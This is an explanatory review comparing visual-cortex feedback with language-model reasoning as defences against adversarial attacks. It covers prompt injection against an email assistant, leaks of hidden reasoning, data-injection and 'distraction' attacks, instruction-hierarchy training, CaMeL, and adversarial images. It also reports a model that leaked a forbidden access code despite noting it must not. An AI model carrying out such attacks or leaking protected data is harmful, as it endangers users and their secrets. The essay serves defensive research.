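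Most large developers already hide the raw reasoning, which conceals ACME's release date if it appears only there, but this protection is incomplete. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which people tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their hidden reasoning. Each model did so at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. That rate is low, but a single leak can expose the date.

Hiding the reasoning also doesn't secure incoming text or the tool calls made during reasoning. It can make a successful attack harder to spot, since the users in Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios would see only the final reply. Developers who want readable reasoning for oversight could keep it visible to themselves and hide it from everyone else, though a brain has no equivalent of the developer.

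### Training a model to rank its sources

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how OpenAI trained a model to follow a fixed order of priority: system, developer, user, tool. They define the order through sets of acceptable responses. Start with all possible responses, B₀, and go down the list. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that source i would accept, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't

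In the ACME example, the system's rule allows only replies without project details, and the user's request narrows these to replies that respond to the email. The email's sender asks for the date, but none of the remaining replies include it, so the model should write back and decline to give it.

During training, a second model generated attacks. It wrote lower-priority messages that conflicted with a rule, tried them on the current version of the model being trained, and revised them based on the results. Apart from the conflict, the tasks were easy, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, so a short program could grade every response. Some tasks only looked forbidden and were included to stop the model from learning to refuse everything.

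The researchers applied this to GPT-5 mini. Its average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, with slightly worse results on ordinary chat. They then paid 127 people to attack it and let them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% against the trained one, and 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model checked each response. But when the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished defender, the attacker's success rate gradually rose, and the checker slowed the rise without stopping it.

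Developers can also direct this training at the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make a model work out how its instructions relate to one another before it starts the task. This trains the model to apply a known specification to the case at hand, which, according to Zaremba and colleagues, is the only condition for a safe answer that extra reasoning can help with.

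Ye and colleagues doubt that this kind of training teaches models to track where text comes from. They think models resist prompt injection mainly by recognizing attacks like those they have seen, so a new style of attack gets through. The OpenAI results count somewhat against this, since the gains carried over to attacks and tasks outside the training. Ye and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini but not the version with the extra training, so nobody has shown whether that version tracks sources better or recognizes a wider range of attacks. Measuring its activations with their method would be a good way to find out.

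A separate check can catch some of what training misses. Kariyappa and Suh had models look for conflicts in the input while they started on an answer, or review a draft before sending it. In one case that a review might catch, a model's instructions contained an access code and forbade the model to reveal it. When a user asked for the instructions as pseudocode, the model wrote in its reasoning that the access code must not appear, then included it in the translation. For GPT-5.3, the best check reduced rule-breaking by 86% against fixed attacks but only 45% against attacks that adapted to the check.

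Anthropic checks both the model's inputs and its actions in many of its products. One check inspects what tools return before the model acts on it, and in the coding product another can block a dangerous action before it is carried out. The Decoder reported in August 2026 that, according to Anthropic, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent had failed in all 129 test scenarios. It also noted that OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

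### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

A developer can instead change the system to make the source of a text harder to mistake. *ASIDE* (2025) does this inside the network. A word normally has the same embedding wherever it appears, but ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, so that from the first layer onwards the network can distinguish data from instructions. In several families of open models, this reduced the success of prompt injection without any safety training. However, the tests covered only single exchanges in which someone had already decided which words were data, and making that decision is the main difficulty with the email at ACME.

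CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes closer to the privacy of cortical state. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it divides the work between two models. The planner reads the user's request, but no untrusted material, and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads the emails and web pages but can return only values, such as a name or a date. Ordinary software runs the program, stores these values as variables, and records where each came from and who may see it.

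At ACME, the planner might write a program that takes each new email, extracts the sender and the question, drafts a reply and checks the recipient before including any project details. The outsider's email can only affect a value that the program uses, and can't add a step. The attacker is then in much the same position as someone with a doctored picture, who can change what a viewer sees but not what the viewer's brain does next.

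*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure than several lighter defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, and completes only modestly less of the legitimate work. CaMeL is also slow, which *ToolFence* (2026) attributes to the long programs the planner has to write, the repairs when they fail, and the extra calls to the quarantined model. The separation also makes it harder for an agent to change its plan because of what it reads, which it sometimes should. For example, an email may say that a meeting has moved and ask for a new booking, but a planner that never sees the email has to anticipate such cases.

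An attacker who can only alter values can still do damage. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. Without a defence, they succeeded 49.1% of the time. Separating the two models, without tracking where values came from, cut this to 25.0%. Some attacks still succeeded because they caused the quarantined model to extract the wrong value. Tracking the data and enforcing rules about their use reduced the success rate only to 23.1%. A stricter mode, which also tracks indirect influence, such as a value that decides whether a step runs, stopped every attack.

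The strict mode works only if someone has written correct rules for every way outside data might affect an action, which the researchers consider much harder in real use than in a test. ACME could easily write a rule against sending release dates to outside addresses, but it would have more trouble deciding which facts in a stranger's email the assistant may rely on when it books a meeting or pays an invoice.

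## Whether further steps remove an error or build on it

Processing steps may lead to a wrong answer even when outsiders can't add to them, as in visual cortex or an agent protected by CaMeL. An early error may fade as processing continues, or persist and grow.

### A state that settles on a false picture

In the cortical formula, h(t+1) = f(h(t), x), the picture x enters again at every step. Suppose that f has two properties:

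- When two states differ, one step on the same picture multiplies the difference by at most ρ, a number below 1.
- When two pictures differ by δ, one step adds at most Kδ to the difference between the states.

Now imagine two copies of the system, one looking at a clean picture and the other at an altered one. If d(t) is the difference between their states after t steps, then

d(t+1) ≤ ρ d(t) + Kδ

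Applying this rule t times gives

d(t) ≤ ρ^t d(0) + Kδ(1 + ρ + … + ρ^(t−1)) = ρ^t d(0) + Kδ(1 − ρ^t)/(1 − ρ)

The first term is what remains of any difference at the start. The second is the most that the altered picture can contribute. With ρ = 0.5, K = 1, δ = 0.1 and a starting difference of 1, the two terms move in opposite directions:

| Steps | Starting error that remains | Most the altered picture can add |
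|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 |

In a system like this, the effect of a wrong starting state fades with further steps, but the effect of an error in the input does not. The wrong first guess about the tilt of Zhaoping's dots was more like a wrong starting state. An adversarial perturbation is part of the input x, so it acts again at every step for as long as the picture stays in view.

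Reducing K would limit the damage, but it would also make the system less sensitive to genuine evidence, which reaches the state by the same route. The figures in the last column are upper limits on the shift, and a shift of 0.20 changes the answer only if the clean picture's state lies that close to the boundary between two answers. Nobody has measured ρ or K for visual cortex, so the calculation shows only that settling is not enough to make a system robust.

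### Attractors and checks against a model of the scene

A set of learned attractors could remove a false input. An attractor is a state that nearby states move towards. A network that has learned one attractor for cats and another for dogs can pull a slightly shifted cat state back to the cat attractor. The system above can't do this, because with ρ below 1 everywhere it has only one resting state for each picture.

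A toy system with a single number as its state shows how attractors help and where they fail:

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + x)

Here tanh is a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and x is the evidence in the picture. A positive h means "cat" and a negative h means "dog". For a clean picture that weakly favours "cat" (x = 0.1), the state settles at 0.97. Suppose an attacker changes x to −0.1, which weakly favours "dog". If the first pass put the state at 0.2, the system still settles on "cat", at 0.95, only 0.02 lower than before. But if the first pass left the state at 0, the same attack makes it settle on "dog", at −0.97. Once x falls below about −0.53, the cat attractor disappears and the system ends at "dog" from any starting point.

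Attractors can therefore remove a small change completely, but they make the outcome depend on the first pass, the part of vision that Elsayed and colleagues designed their attack to mislead. If the first pass ends on the wrong side of the boundary between attractors, further steps reinforce the error.

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte want artificial networks to settle into an attractor that represents the image and stay there. The usual training method only rewards a recurrent network for having the right output after a fixed number of steps, so its state may drift away afterwards. They suggest training the dynamics directly instead.

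In their account of recurrence as iterative inference, the system can also remove a false input by checking each guess against a model of the scene. It starts with a hypothesis z about which objects are present and where. Its internal model gives p(z), how likely that scene is, and p(x | z), how likely the picture x would be if the scene were real. Feedback connections carry the prediction down to earlier areas, where the system compares it with the picture. The system then adjusts z to reduce the mismatch and repeats the process until the hypothesis stops improving. Zhaoping's feedback check on the dots is a small example of the same idea.

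This should help against adversarial changes because a hypothesis has to account for the whole picture. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that a feedforward classifier gives weight to any feature that separated the classes in training, however little of the image that feature explains. An attacker can exploit many such features with tiny changes. Suppose instead that a system predicts one cat picture and one dog picture, which differ by 40 steps out of 255 at every pixel, and picks whichever is closer to the input image. If the input matched the cat picture perfectly, an attacker changing every pixel by the same amount would need to move each one by more than 20 steps to make the system pick the dog, compared with only about one step for the panda picture.

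A real model has to allow for many different cats and dogs, and an attacker can look for the places where the two categories come closest. If the altered picture fits "dog" better under the system's model, further steps will lead the system to "dog" more reliably. The experimental support is also thin. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte cite two recurrent networks that use such models and resist adversarial changes better, but they acknowledge that these are simple networks trained on easy tasks.

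### A chain of thought that can go off track

In a chain of thought, a mistaken line stays in the context, and the language model may build on it or detect it and go back. A simple mathematical model with invented rates can illustrate the balance between the two. Nobody has measured these rates for a real system.

Suppose that a chain is always in one of two states, on track or derailed. At each step, a chain that is on track derails with probability e, and a derailed chain recovers with probability r. If D(n) is the probability that the chain is derailed after n steps, then

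D(n+1) = (1 − r) D(n) + e (1 − D(n))

and for a chain that starts on track,

D(n) = e/(e + r) × (1 − (1 − e − r)^n)

With e = 0.01 and no recovery, about 63% of chains are derailed after 100 steps, and nearly all are after 1,000. With r = 0.05, about 17% are derailed after 100 steps, and that share stays the same in longer chains. The leaked secret at ACME resembles the case without recovery because it cannot be undone, whereas a model can still correct a wrong intermediate conclusion.

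If an attack has already corrupted the model's quick response, every chain starts derailed. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.05, the share of derailed chains falls from 100% to about 62% after ten steps and 20% after 50, approaching the same 17%. Extra steps therefore reduce the share of derailed chains when it starts above e/(e + r) and increase it when it starts below. This may be one reason longer reasoning makes some attacks less successful and others more so.

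The equation for D(n) has the same form as the one for the altered picture, with 1 − e − r in place of ρ and e in place of Kδ. In both, the effect of the starting state fades, and the disturbance at each step determines how much error remains.

Attacker text that stays in the context could raise that level by increasing e, since the model could follow the text at any step. It could also reduce r, if the model stops applying the rule that would correct it or builds on its own mistaken conclusion without rechecking it. If e rose to 0.03 and r fell to 0.02, about 60% of chains would be derailed after 100 steps instead of 17%. Kariyappa and Suh's English-only test gives some evidence that recovery can become harder in a long context. A clear rule that the model keeps applying should have the opposite effect, as it seems to have done in the chain of thought about 66 × 53.

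In real chains, the chance of derailing probably changes from step to step. In the two-state model, the risk can only rise steadily or fall steadily, so the model can't reproduce how the success of the times-seven attack on o1 models rose and then fell. A chain can also derail at the end, when no steps remain for recovery, as in the white-box attack that turned a correct 259 into 42.

### What a theorem about longer chains establishes

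Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, apply the mathematics of settling systems directly to written reasoning. They represent the whole prompt as one vector x and the model's progress after k steps as another vector h(k), with h(k) = f(h(k−1), x) and a starting state of zero. They assume that f satisfies

‖f(h₁, x₁) − f(h₂, x₂)‖ ≤ γ‖h₁ − h₂‖ + C‖x₁ − x₂‖

with γ below 1. Apart from the letters, these are the two properties assumed for the cortical formula, with γ for ρ and C for K. From them, the researchers derive a limit on how far a change δ in the prompt can move the state after K steps (K now counts steps):

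‖shift‖ ≤ (Aγ^K + C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)) ‖δ‖

where A is the largest shift after the first step, relative to the size of δ.

The first of Wang and colleagues' two conclusions is that this limit falls as the chain gets longer, so more reasoning makes a model more robust. Their formula does not support this. Because both chains start from the same state, they can differ by at most C‖δ‖ after one step, so A is no larger than C. The limit therefore rises with every step towards C‖δ‖/(1 − γ), like the last column of the table above. It could fall only if the first step were more sensitive to the prompt than the whole chain is in the long run, and their assumptions rule that out.

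The second conclusion is that even an endless chain can't remove the effect of a perturbation. Suppose that the answer stays the same as long as the state moves by less than R. In the limit of endless reasoning, the theorem guarantees the answer only when

‖δ‖ ≤ R(1 − γ)/C

A larger change might still do no harm, because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the effect. But some systems that meet the assumptions, such as f(h, x) = γh + Cx, reach that bound in the long run, so the assumptions alone don't guarantee that the effect disappears. The researchers give an extreme example in which someone "perturbs" a numerical problem into a coding problem. No amount of reasoning will then recover the answer to the original question.

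The assumption about γ is also doubtful for written reasoning. Because a model draws discrete tokens, a small change in its activations can switch it from "ignore this" to "follow this", after which the chains with and without the change may have little in common. Wang and colleagues estimated γ from data and got values between 0.014 and 0.896, all below 1. But they assumed that their formula held exactly, so the estimates don't test the formula independently.

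Their experiments are more informative about chain length than the theorem is. They tested four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on questions from three sets of difficult problems. They worded the instructions in 11 to 29 ways and measured how much the answers varied. Their score is 0 if every wording leads to the same answer and 1 if every wording leads to a different one. On competition mathematics, it was 0.475 for Llama 2 and 0.097 for the much newer Qwen3. Answers generally varied less in chains with more steps. When the researchers told the models to use a set number of steps, from 1 to 16, the variation fell as the number increased, then levelled off above zero.

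One would expect this pattern if extra steps remove some errors but leave others that further steps don't remove. However, the results for different lengths pool all four models, and the stronger models tend to write longer chains, so some of the fall may come from better models instead of longer reasoning. Also, the altered prompts came from software that searches for wordings that improve a model's performance, not from an attacker searching for wordings that worsen it.

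### Why the longest traces fail more often

Zaremba and colleagues compared the 5% of reasoning traces that used the most computation at each effort setting with traces of median length. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the longest traces. They think the model gets stuck in unproductive loops in these cases, which they call "nerd sniping".

This is compatible with their main result because the two comparisons measure different things. When the researchers raised the effort setting, they changed the amount of reasoning on all inputs. Within one setting, the length of a trace depends on the model's progress, and the longest traces are likely to be those in which something has gone wrong. Similarly, patients who stay in hospital longest may be the least healthy even if longer stays help patients on average.

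An invented example shows how both results can hold. In it, 95% of attacked prompts are ordinary and 5% are confusing, and the confusing ones always produce the longest traces. At low effort, the attack succeeds on 20% of ordinary prompts and 60% of confusing ones. At high effort, it succeeds on 5% and 40%. More reasoning therefore helps with both kinds of prompt, and the overall success rate of the attack falls from 22% to about 7%. But at high effort, the attack still succeeds eight times as often on the prompts with the longest traces as on the rest.

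The extra length itself may also do harm, for example because the model keeps returning to the attacker's text. The comparison can't separate this from the effect of confusing prompts. An experimenter could separate them by stopping some of the longest traces at the median length, asking for an answer, and checking whether the attack succeeds less often.

The distinction matters because attackers may be able to cause these loops. Zaremba and colleagues report that their automated attacker sometimes found a "distraction attack", which could make the model spend an abnormally large amount of reasoning on something other than the rule it was supposed to follow. A developer who allows more reasoning may get more of this distraction. But the developer can see how long a trace is, so an unusually long one could serve as a warning.

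### Continuous thoughts under attack

Latent reasoning has features of both cortical processing and a written chain of thought. The intermediate steps stay inside the network, as they do in the brain, but researchers can attack the network with full access to its parameters. In one version, called continuous thoughts, the model feeds an internal vector back in as its next input instead of using it to choose a token. The model keeps the earlier vectors, so the record of past steps still grows, but people can't read it as text. Such models typically use only about ten of these vectors before answering.

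Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* that keeping the steps internal did not make these models robust. They attacked five latent models that solve mathematics problems and two small models that reason in writing. For each problem, they used a white-box search to choose five tokens to put before the unchanged question. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

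| Model | Reasoning | Clean | With five added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Written | 40.7% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Written | 77.3% | 61.4% |
| CODI | Latent | 56.0% | 3.9% |
| SIM-CoT | Latent | 42.7% | 0.9% |
| PCCoT | Latent | 48.3% | 1.1% |
| CoLaR | Latent | 27.3% | 0.2% |
| RoT | Latent | 24.3% | 4.2% |

CODI is built on Llama-3.2-1B, so the comparison between those two is the fairest. CODI did better on clean problems and far worse under attack. The gap may partly reflect the method of attack, if the search works more easily through continuous vectors than through a chain of sampled tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because the latent models were also more vulnerable to a fixed set of irrelevant sentences containing numbers, which required no access to the parameters.

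The attacks greatly changed the text models' latent vectors, which suggests that the false input was affecting the reasoning itself. The accuracy figures compare kinds of reasoning, not numbers of steps, so they don't show whether the error grew from one vector to the next. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) gives more direct evidence that an error can grow. It describes a backdoor attack in which a model's repeated passes amplified a small change at the input into a wrong answer.

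Chen and colleagues found a different failure in three latent models that answer questions about images. They changed each pixel by at most 4 of 255 levels, choosing the changes that most favoured a wrong answer just before latent reasoning began. On one visual search test, accuracy fell from 70–73% to 0.3–6.3%. Yet the latent vectors barely changed, and replacing them with zeros made almost no difference to accuracy. The attack had biased the models' initial preference, and the later steps apparently had too little influence to correct it.

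Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, found something similar in text. They trained four open models to use continuous thoughts, then gave each model the latent vectors it had produced for a different question. The accuracy of Llama 3 8B on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 60.9% to 61.0%. When they swapped written chains of thought, it fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. A model that gives the same answer with another question's reasoning is probably not using that reasoning much, so these numbers don't show that latent reasoning is more robust. The models were trained with five latent vectors on simple logic puzzles and then tested on quite different questions, so better-trained models may depend more on their latent steps.

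### Looped networks under noise

Looped networks resemble the cortical formula more closely. They apply the same layers repeatedly to an internal state, replacing it on each pass. In language models, researchers also call this recurrent depth. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes models that think in latent form as fragile and hard to train, and cites a report that training one recurrent model can take as much computation as training a feedforward model ten times its size. A non-exhaustive search found no attack tests on looped language models. There is more evidence from looped vision networks, mostly about difficult or noisy images.

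In *LoopViT*, Shu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a looped network for ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. With 18 million parameters, it solved 65.8% of the puzzles in the first version of the test, compared with 60.4% for a group of feedforward networks with 73 million parameters in total. The grid enters only at the start, and each pass then works on the result of the last. If such a network shrank all differences between inputs at every step, it would lose the puzzle as quickly as it lost an attacker's change to the grid. Any network that has to keep information about its input may therefore keep false information too.

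LoopViT stops when its predictions become confident enough, which saves computation on easy puzzles. The network in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte, 2026) also varies how long it runs. It relies on later steps when part of an object is hidden, although its training included no such images, and its timing partly matches how long people take on the same images. Varying the number of steps is useful when difficult inputs produce uncertain predictions. But adversarial images can make a classifier confidently wrong, and a network that stops when it is confident might then stop before later steps could correct the error.

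Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant noise tests in *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time*. They trained looped networks on small photographs with a little random noise, then tested them on images with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and stronger noise. With the most severe damage, their network Conv-LiGRU classified 52.5% of images correctly, compared with 39.6% for a feedforward network with six times as many parameters. More damage also required more steps. In one comparison, a looped network reached 60% accuracy after 6 steps at a medium level of noise and after 13 steps at the highest level.

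Further steps did not always help. Conv-GRU, a similar looped network, got worse on damaged images if it ran for too long. After about 20 steps its state had almost stopped changing, yet its error on the task kept growing. Conv-LiGRU also settled, but its error went down. Tran and colleagues conclude that a settled state does not guarantee a good answer, as the convergence calculation would suggest.

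To decide when to stop, the researchers gave the networks a second task with a known answer. They rotated each image by a random quarter turn, had the network work out the rotation, and used the number of steps at which it did this best. This independent check worked fairly well, but not on every image. For one noisy picture of a cat, the network became steadily more confident that the picture showed a cat while getting the rotation wrong.

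Tran and colleagues tested only random damage, but an attacker would choose the change that did the most harm after all the steps had run. Researchers can practically test such attacks on a looped network by unrolling it, computing the worst perturbation for any number of steps, and measuring whether accuracy rises or falls as the number of steps grows.

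## Whether written reasoning can repair a misperceived image

Researchers have tested people, monkeys and language models on adversarial images, so these images allow the closest comparison between cortical feedback and written reasoning. Feedback in cortex changes the visual representation itself. When Kar and DiCarlo silenced part of the prefrontal cortex, the object in an image became harder to identify from activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex.

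A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, usually works in two stages. A vision encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers called features. A language model then takes in the features and the question and writes its reasoning. It can use the features again at every token, but its writing doesn't change them. If an attack has made the features of a cat resemble those of a dog, the model has to reason from the dog-like features.

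### What reasoning can add to fixed features

Information theory limits what this reasoning can achieve. Let y be the correct label, z the features and r the written reasoning. The model writes r from z and the question, without access to the picture itself, so

I(y; r) ≤ I(y; z)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Reasoning therefore can't recover evidence that the encoder has lost. It can still correct an answer if the right evidence is somewhere in the features and the model's quick response neglected it. The brain has a further option in Zhaoping's theory, because later areas can query V1 for detail that the first pass left out.

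McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, give an example with an attacked picture of an American coot, a black water bird. They had three vision-language models describe the picture, then gave only the descriptions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to choose a label, both with little reasoning and with more. The model with no defence against attacks described an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" either way. A somewhat more robust model described a black duck, and Claude chose "drake" either way. The most robust model described a black bird that might be a duck. From this description, Claude chose "redshank", a wading bird, with little reasoning and the correct "American coot" with more.

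This is an extreme case, because Claude had only a sentence or so to work from, whereas a normal vision-language model has all the image features. But extra reasoning also did not make Claude more accurate across the whole set of attacked pictures when it relied on the undefended model's descriptions.

On unaltered pictures, reasoning seems to help mainly by combining details the model has already recognized correctly. In *From Perception to Integration*, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) tested four models on simple judgments, such as the colour of a marked shape or which side of a line has more dots. Without reasoning, the models averaged 87% to 91%. Another task, identifying which side of a partly covered scene contained more red circles, required several such judgments at once. Guessing would give 50% on this task, and the models averaged 59% without reasoning and 76% with it. If an attack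 changed how the encoder represented the circles, a model could add them up correctly and still get the wrong total.

### An early test with full access to the model

*Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports white-box image attacks on three open models. The study predates reasoning models in their present form. The three models reasoned because they were prompted to, and one of them, LLaVA, first needed extra training to do so.

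One attack altered the image's pixels solely to change the letter of the model's multiple-choice answer. On questions about everyday scenes, it cut LLaVA's accuracy to 0.7% without reasoning and 36.2% with reasoning. The comparison is biased in favor of reasoning because the researchers used only questions that the models had answered correctly with reasoning.

Although the attack targeted only the answer, the reasoning also changed in 84% to 100% of successful attacks. In one example, a model wrote that a panda was a monkey wearing sunglasses. The researchers then designed an attack that also pushed the model to skip its reasoning and answer immediately. This reduced LLaVA's accuracy to 12.0%, removing most of the protection that reasoning had appeared to provide.

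Written reasoning also gave little protection against a more recent white-box attack. Chen and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reasons in writing, with the same small pixel changes they used on their latent models. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 11% on one visual test and from 56% to 18% on another. The latent models, which were built on it, did even worse.

### Two descriptions of the same result

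Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, on Attack-Bard. This is a set of 200 pictures that other researchers had altered, with an ε of 16/255, to fool Google's Bard chatbot, so for o1-v it was a transfer attack. The prompt listed the possible labels, and any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker.

Zaremba and colleagues report that more reasoning consistently improved robustness on these pictures. McDonald and colleagues emphasize how small the improvement was. By their reading of the same curve, the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. In OpenAI's text tests, by contrast, the success rate often fell towards zero.

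Both descriptions are accurate, but the second is more useful for judging reasoning as a defence. A fall of seven percentage points is about 14 of the 200 pictures. Some of that fall may also have little to do with the attack, because more reasoning improved the model's accuracy on the clean versions too. A model that gets better at telling one kind of beetle from another will make fewer mistakes on attacked beetles even if it does nothing to counter the attack. The image tests also specially prompted the model to focus on robustness, which the text tests did not. Zaremba and colleagues leave stronger image attacks to future work.

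People might do much better on these pictures, because unhurried viewers made relatively few errors at the same ε in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments. But neither OpenAI nor McDonald and colleagues tested people on Attack-Bard.

### Robust features first, reasoning second

To explain the weak result on images, McDonald and colleagues propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, which states that extra computation at inference time helps more when the model's training data better reflect the components of the attacked data. A model resists an attack by following an instruction, such as "ignore small disturbances in the picture", but it must first represent the attacked picture well enough for the instruction to apply. Adversarial training can provide this ability because it exposes the model to both attacked pictures and instructions, which the model may learn to combine.

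The hypothesis predicts that models which are already robust will gain the most from further computation. To test this, the researchers compared three versions of LLaVA:

- **LLaVA-v1.5** had no adversarial training. Under attack, it answered 0% of a standard set of questions about pictures correctly.
- **FARE-LLaVA** had an encoder that its developers had briefly retrained on attacked images, with an ε of 2/255. It answered 23% correctly.
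- **Delta2-LLaVA** had adversarial training throughout, both when its encoder learned from web images and when the whole model learned to follow instructions about pictures, with an ε of 8/255. It answered 61% correctly.

In the first experiment, each model had to describe a picture of baseball players that also contained a written insult and a written refusal to answer. A white-box attacker changed the pixels by up to 16 steps to make the model repeat that text. In one condition, the prompt specified that the model should describe only the parts of the picture that were not text.

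The researchers measured robustness by the attacker's loss,

L = −log p(target text | picture, prompt)

which is high when the model is unlikely to produce the text the attacker wants. Each additional unit of loss makes that text at least 2.7 times less likely. The table gives the loss after 300 steps of the attack.

| Model | Without the specification | With the specification |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
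| FARE-LLaVA | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 12.4 | 21.1 |

For Delta2-LLaVA, the specification made the attacker's text at least several thousand times less likely. It made no real difference to FARE-LLaVA and seemed to make LLaVA-v1.5 slightly worse.

This supports the hypothesis less strongly than it appears to, because the researchers began each model's response with a correct description of the picture. The model could then obey the specification simply by stopping there. When they removed this description, the specification no longer protected any of the models. Random words in its place gave Delta2-LLaVA almost no benefit. The result therefore shows that a robust model can stick to a correct description under attack, but not that it could have produced that description itself.

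### More computation without more reasoning

The second experiment varied the amount of computation by repeating a sentence in the prompt, rather than by having the models reason. The prompt asked for the shape of a football in a picture and told the model to trust the accompanying text if it conflicted with the picture. That text, "A round soccer ball sits in the grass", appeared between zero and five times. The attacker had up to 100 steps and a large ε of 64/255 to try to make the model answer "Cube".

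Across 12 versions of this task, covering the shape, colour and texture of objects in four pictures, the average number of steps needed to break Delta2-LLaVA rose from 25 with no added sentences to 63 with five. The average rose only from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA-v1.5 and from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE-LLaVA. FARE-LLaVA benefited more when the limit was 16/255, closer to the attacks in its training, taking 19 steps to break with no added sentences and 27 with five.

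These results fit the hypothesis well, but the prompt states the correct answer five times, whereas a reasoning model has to work out for itself that the ball is round. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how models weigh trusted text against a doctored picture than about reasoning. Prompt length alone does not seem to explain the effect, since random words gave Delta2-LLaVA a smaller and less consistent benefit, although the researchers tested random words on only one picture.

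Successful attacks on LLaVA-v1.5 looked like noise and left the ball round, but to make Delta2-LLaVA answer "Cube", the attacker had to make the ball look like a cube. The resemblance had to be stronger when the prompt contained the correct description. As with the altered animals that Gaziv and colleagues showed to people, "Cube" is less clearly a mistake if the picture shows something like a cube.

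### Reasoning about the Attack-Bard pictures

McDonald and colleagues then returned to Attack-Bard and had the models reason in the ordinary way. Each model either gave a label immediately or first wrote up to 500 tokens, including a detailed description of the picture. The three LLaVA models chose from 30 labels, and two much larger models chose from 1,000.

| Model | Clean, no reasoning | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, no reasoning | Attacked, with reasoning |
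|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

On attacked pictures, only the two adversarially trained models' improvements met the researchers' significance threshold (p < 0.01). But LLaVA-v1.5 also improved, by 6.5 points (p = 0.042), and with 200 pictures this is not clearly different from FARE-LLaVA's gain of 9.5 points.

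With reasoning, LLaVA-v1.5 labelled 44.5% of the attacked pictures correctly. FARE-LLaVA, which has a lightly retrained encoder, labelled 56.0% correctly without reasoning. On this test, retraining the encoder helped more than adding a chain of thought. The large models gained little from reasoning on attacked pictures, so size doesn't seem to replace robust features.

The most relevant experiment used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, an open model trained with reinforcement learning to reason. The researchers retrained its encoder on attacked images and fixed the number of reasoning tokens. Thousands of reasoning tokens brought little improvement on Attack-Bard before the retraining but a significant improvement afterwards.

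One picture shows a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model referred to the snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens of reasoning and answered correctly. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded it was absent and answered incorrectly. Reasoning about the snout could help only if the encoder had preserved information about it.

In variations on this experiment, the researchers retrained the encoder with a smaller ε, such as 4/255. The model was then more accurate on attacked pictures with a single reasoning token but gained less from further reasoning. The researchers suggest that training had already captured most of the available improvement. The evidence therefore suggests that reasoning needs reasonably robust features, but that the most robust models do not always gain the most from it.

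Something similar may be true of the brain. Even the early response in IT is about as robust as an adversarially trained network, so cortical feedback may start from better features than an ordinary vision-language model has.

### When words get in the way

Even accurate features can be hard to put into words. In a 1990 experiment, people who described a face were later worse at recognizing it than people who had not described it. This effect, called verbal overshadowing, also occurs with some other things that are easier to see than to describe. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) examines whether written reasoning harms models on tasks where verbal thinking harms people.

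The face task used 500 generated problems. In each, a model was shown one face and had to find the same person among five candidates. All the faces in a problem fitted the same description, including age group, eye colour and hair type, so a description that covered only these features couldn't identify the right one. Accuracy fell with reasoning in all six models, although in one the drop was not statistically significant. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2% and Claude 3 Opus from 44.0% to 29.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by far the best at the task, fell only from 97.8% to 94.8%, so reasoning may reduce accuracy less in models that distinguish faces well.

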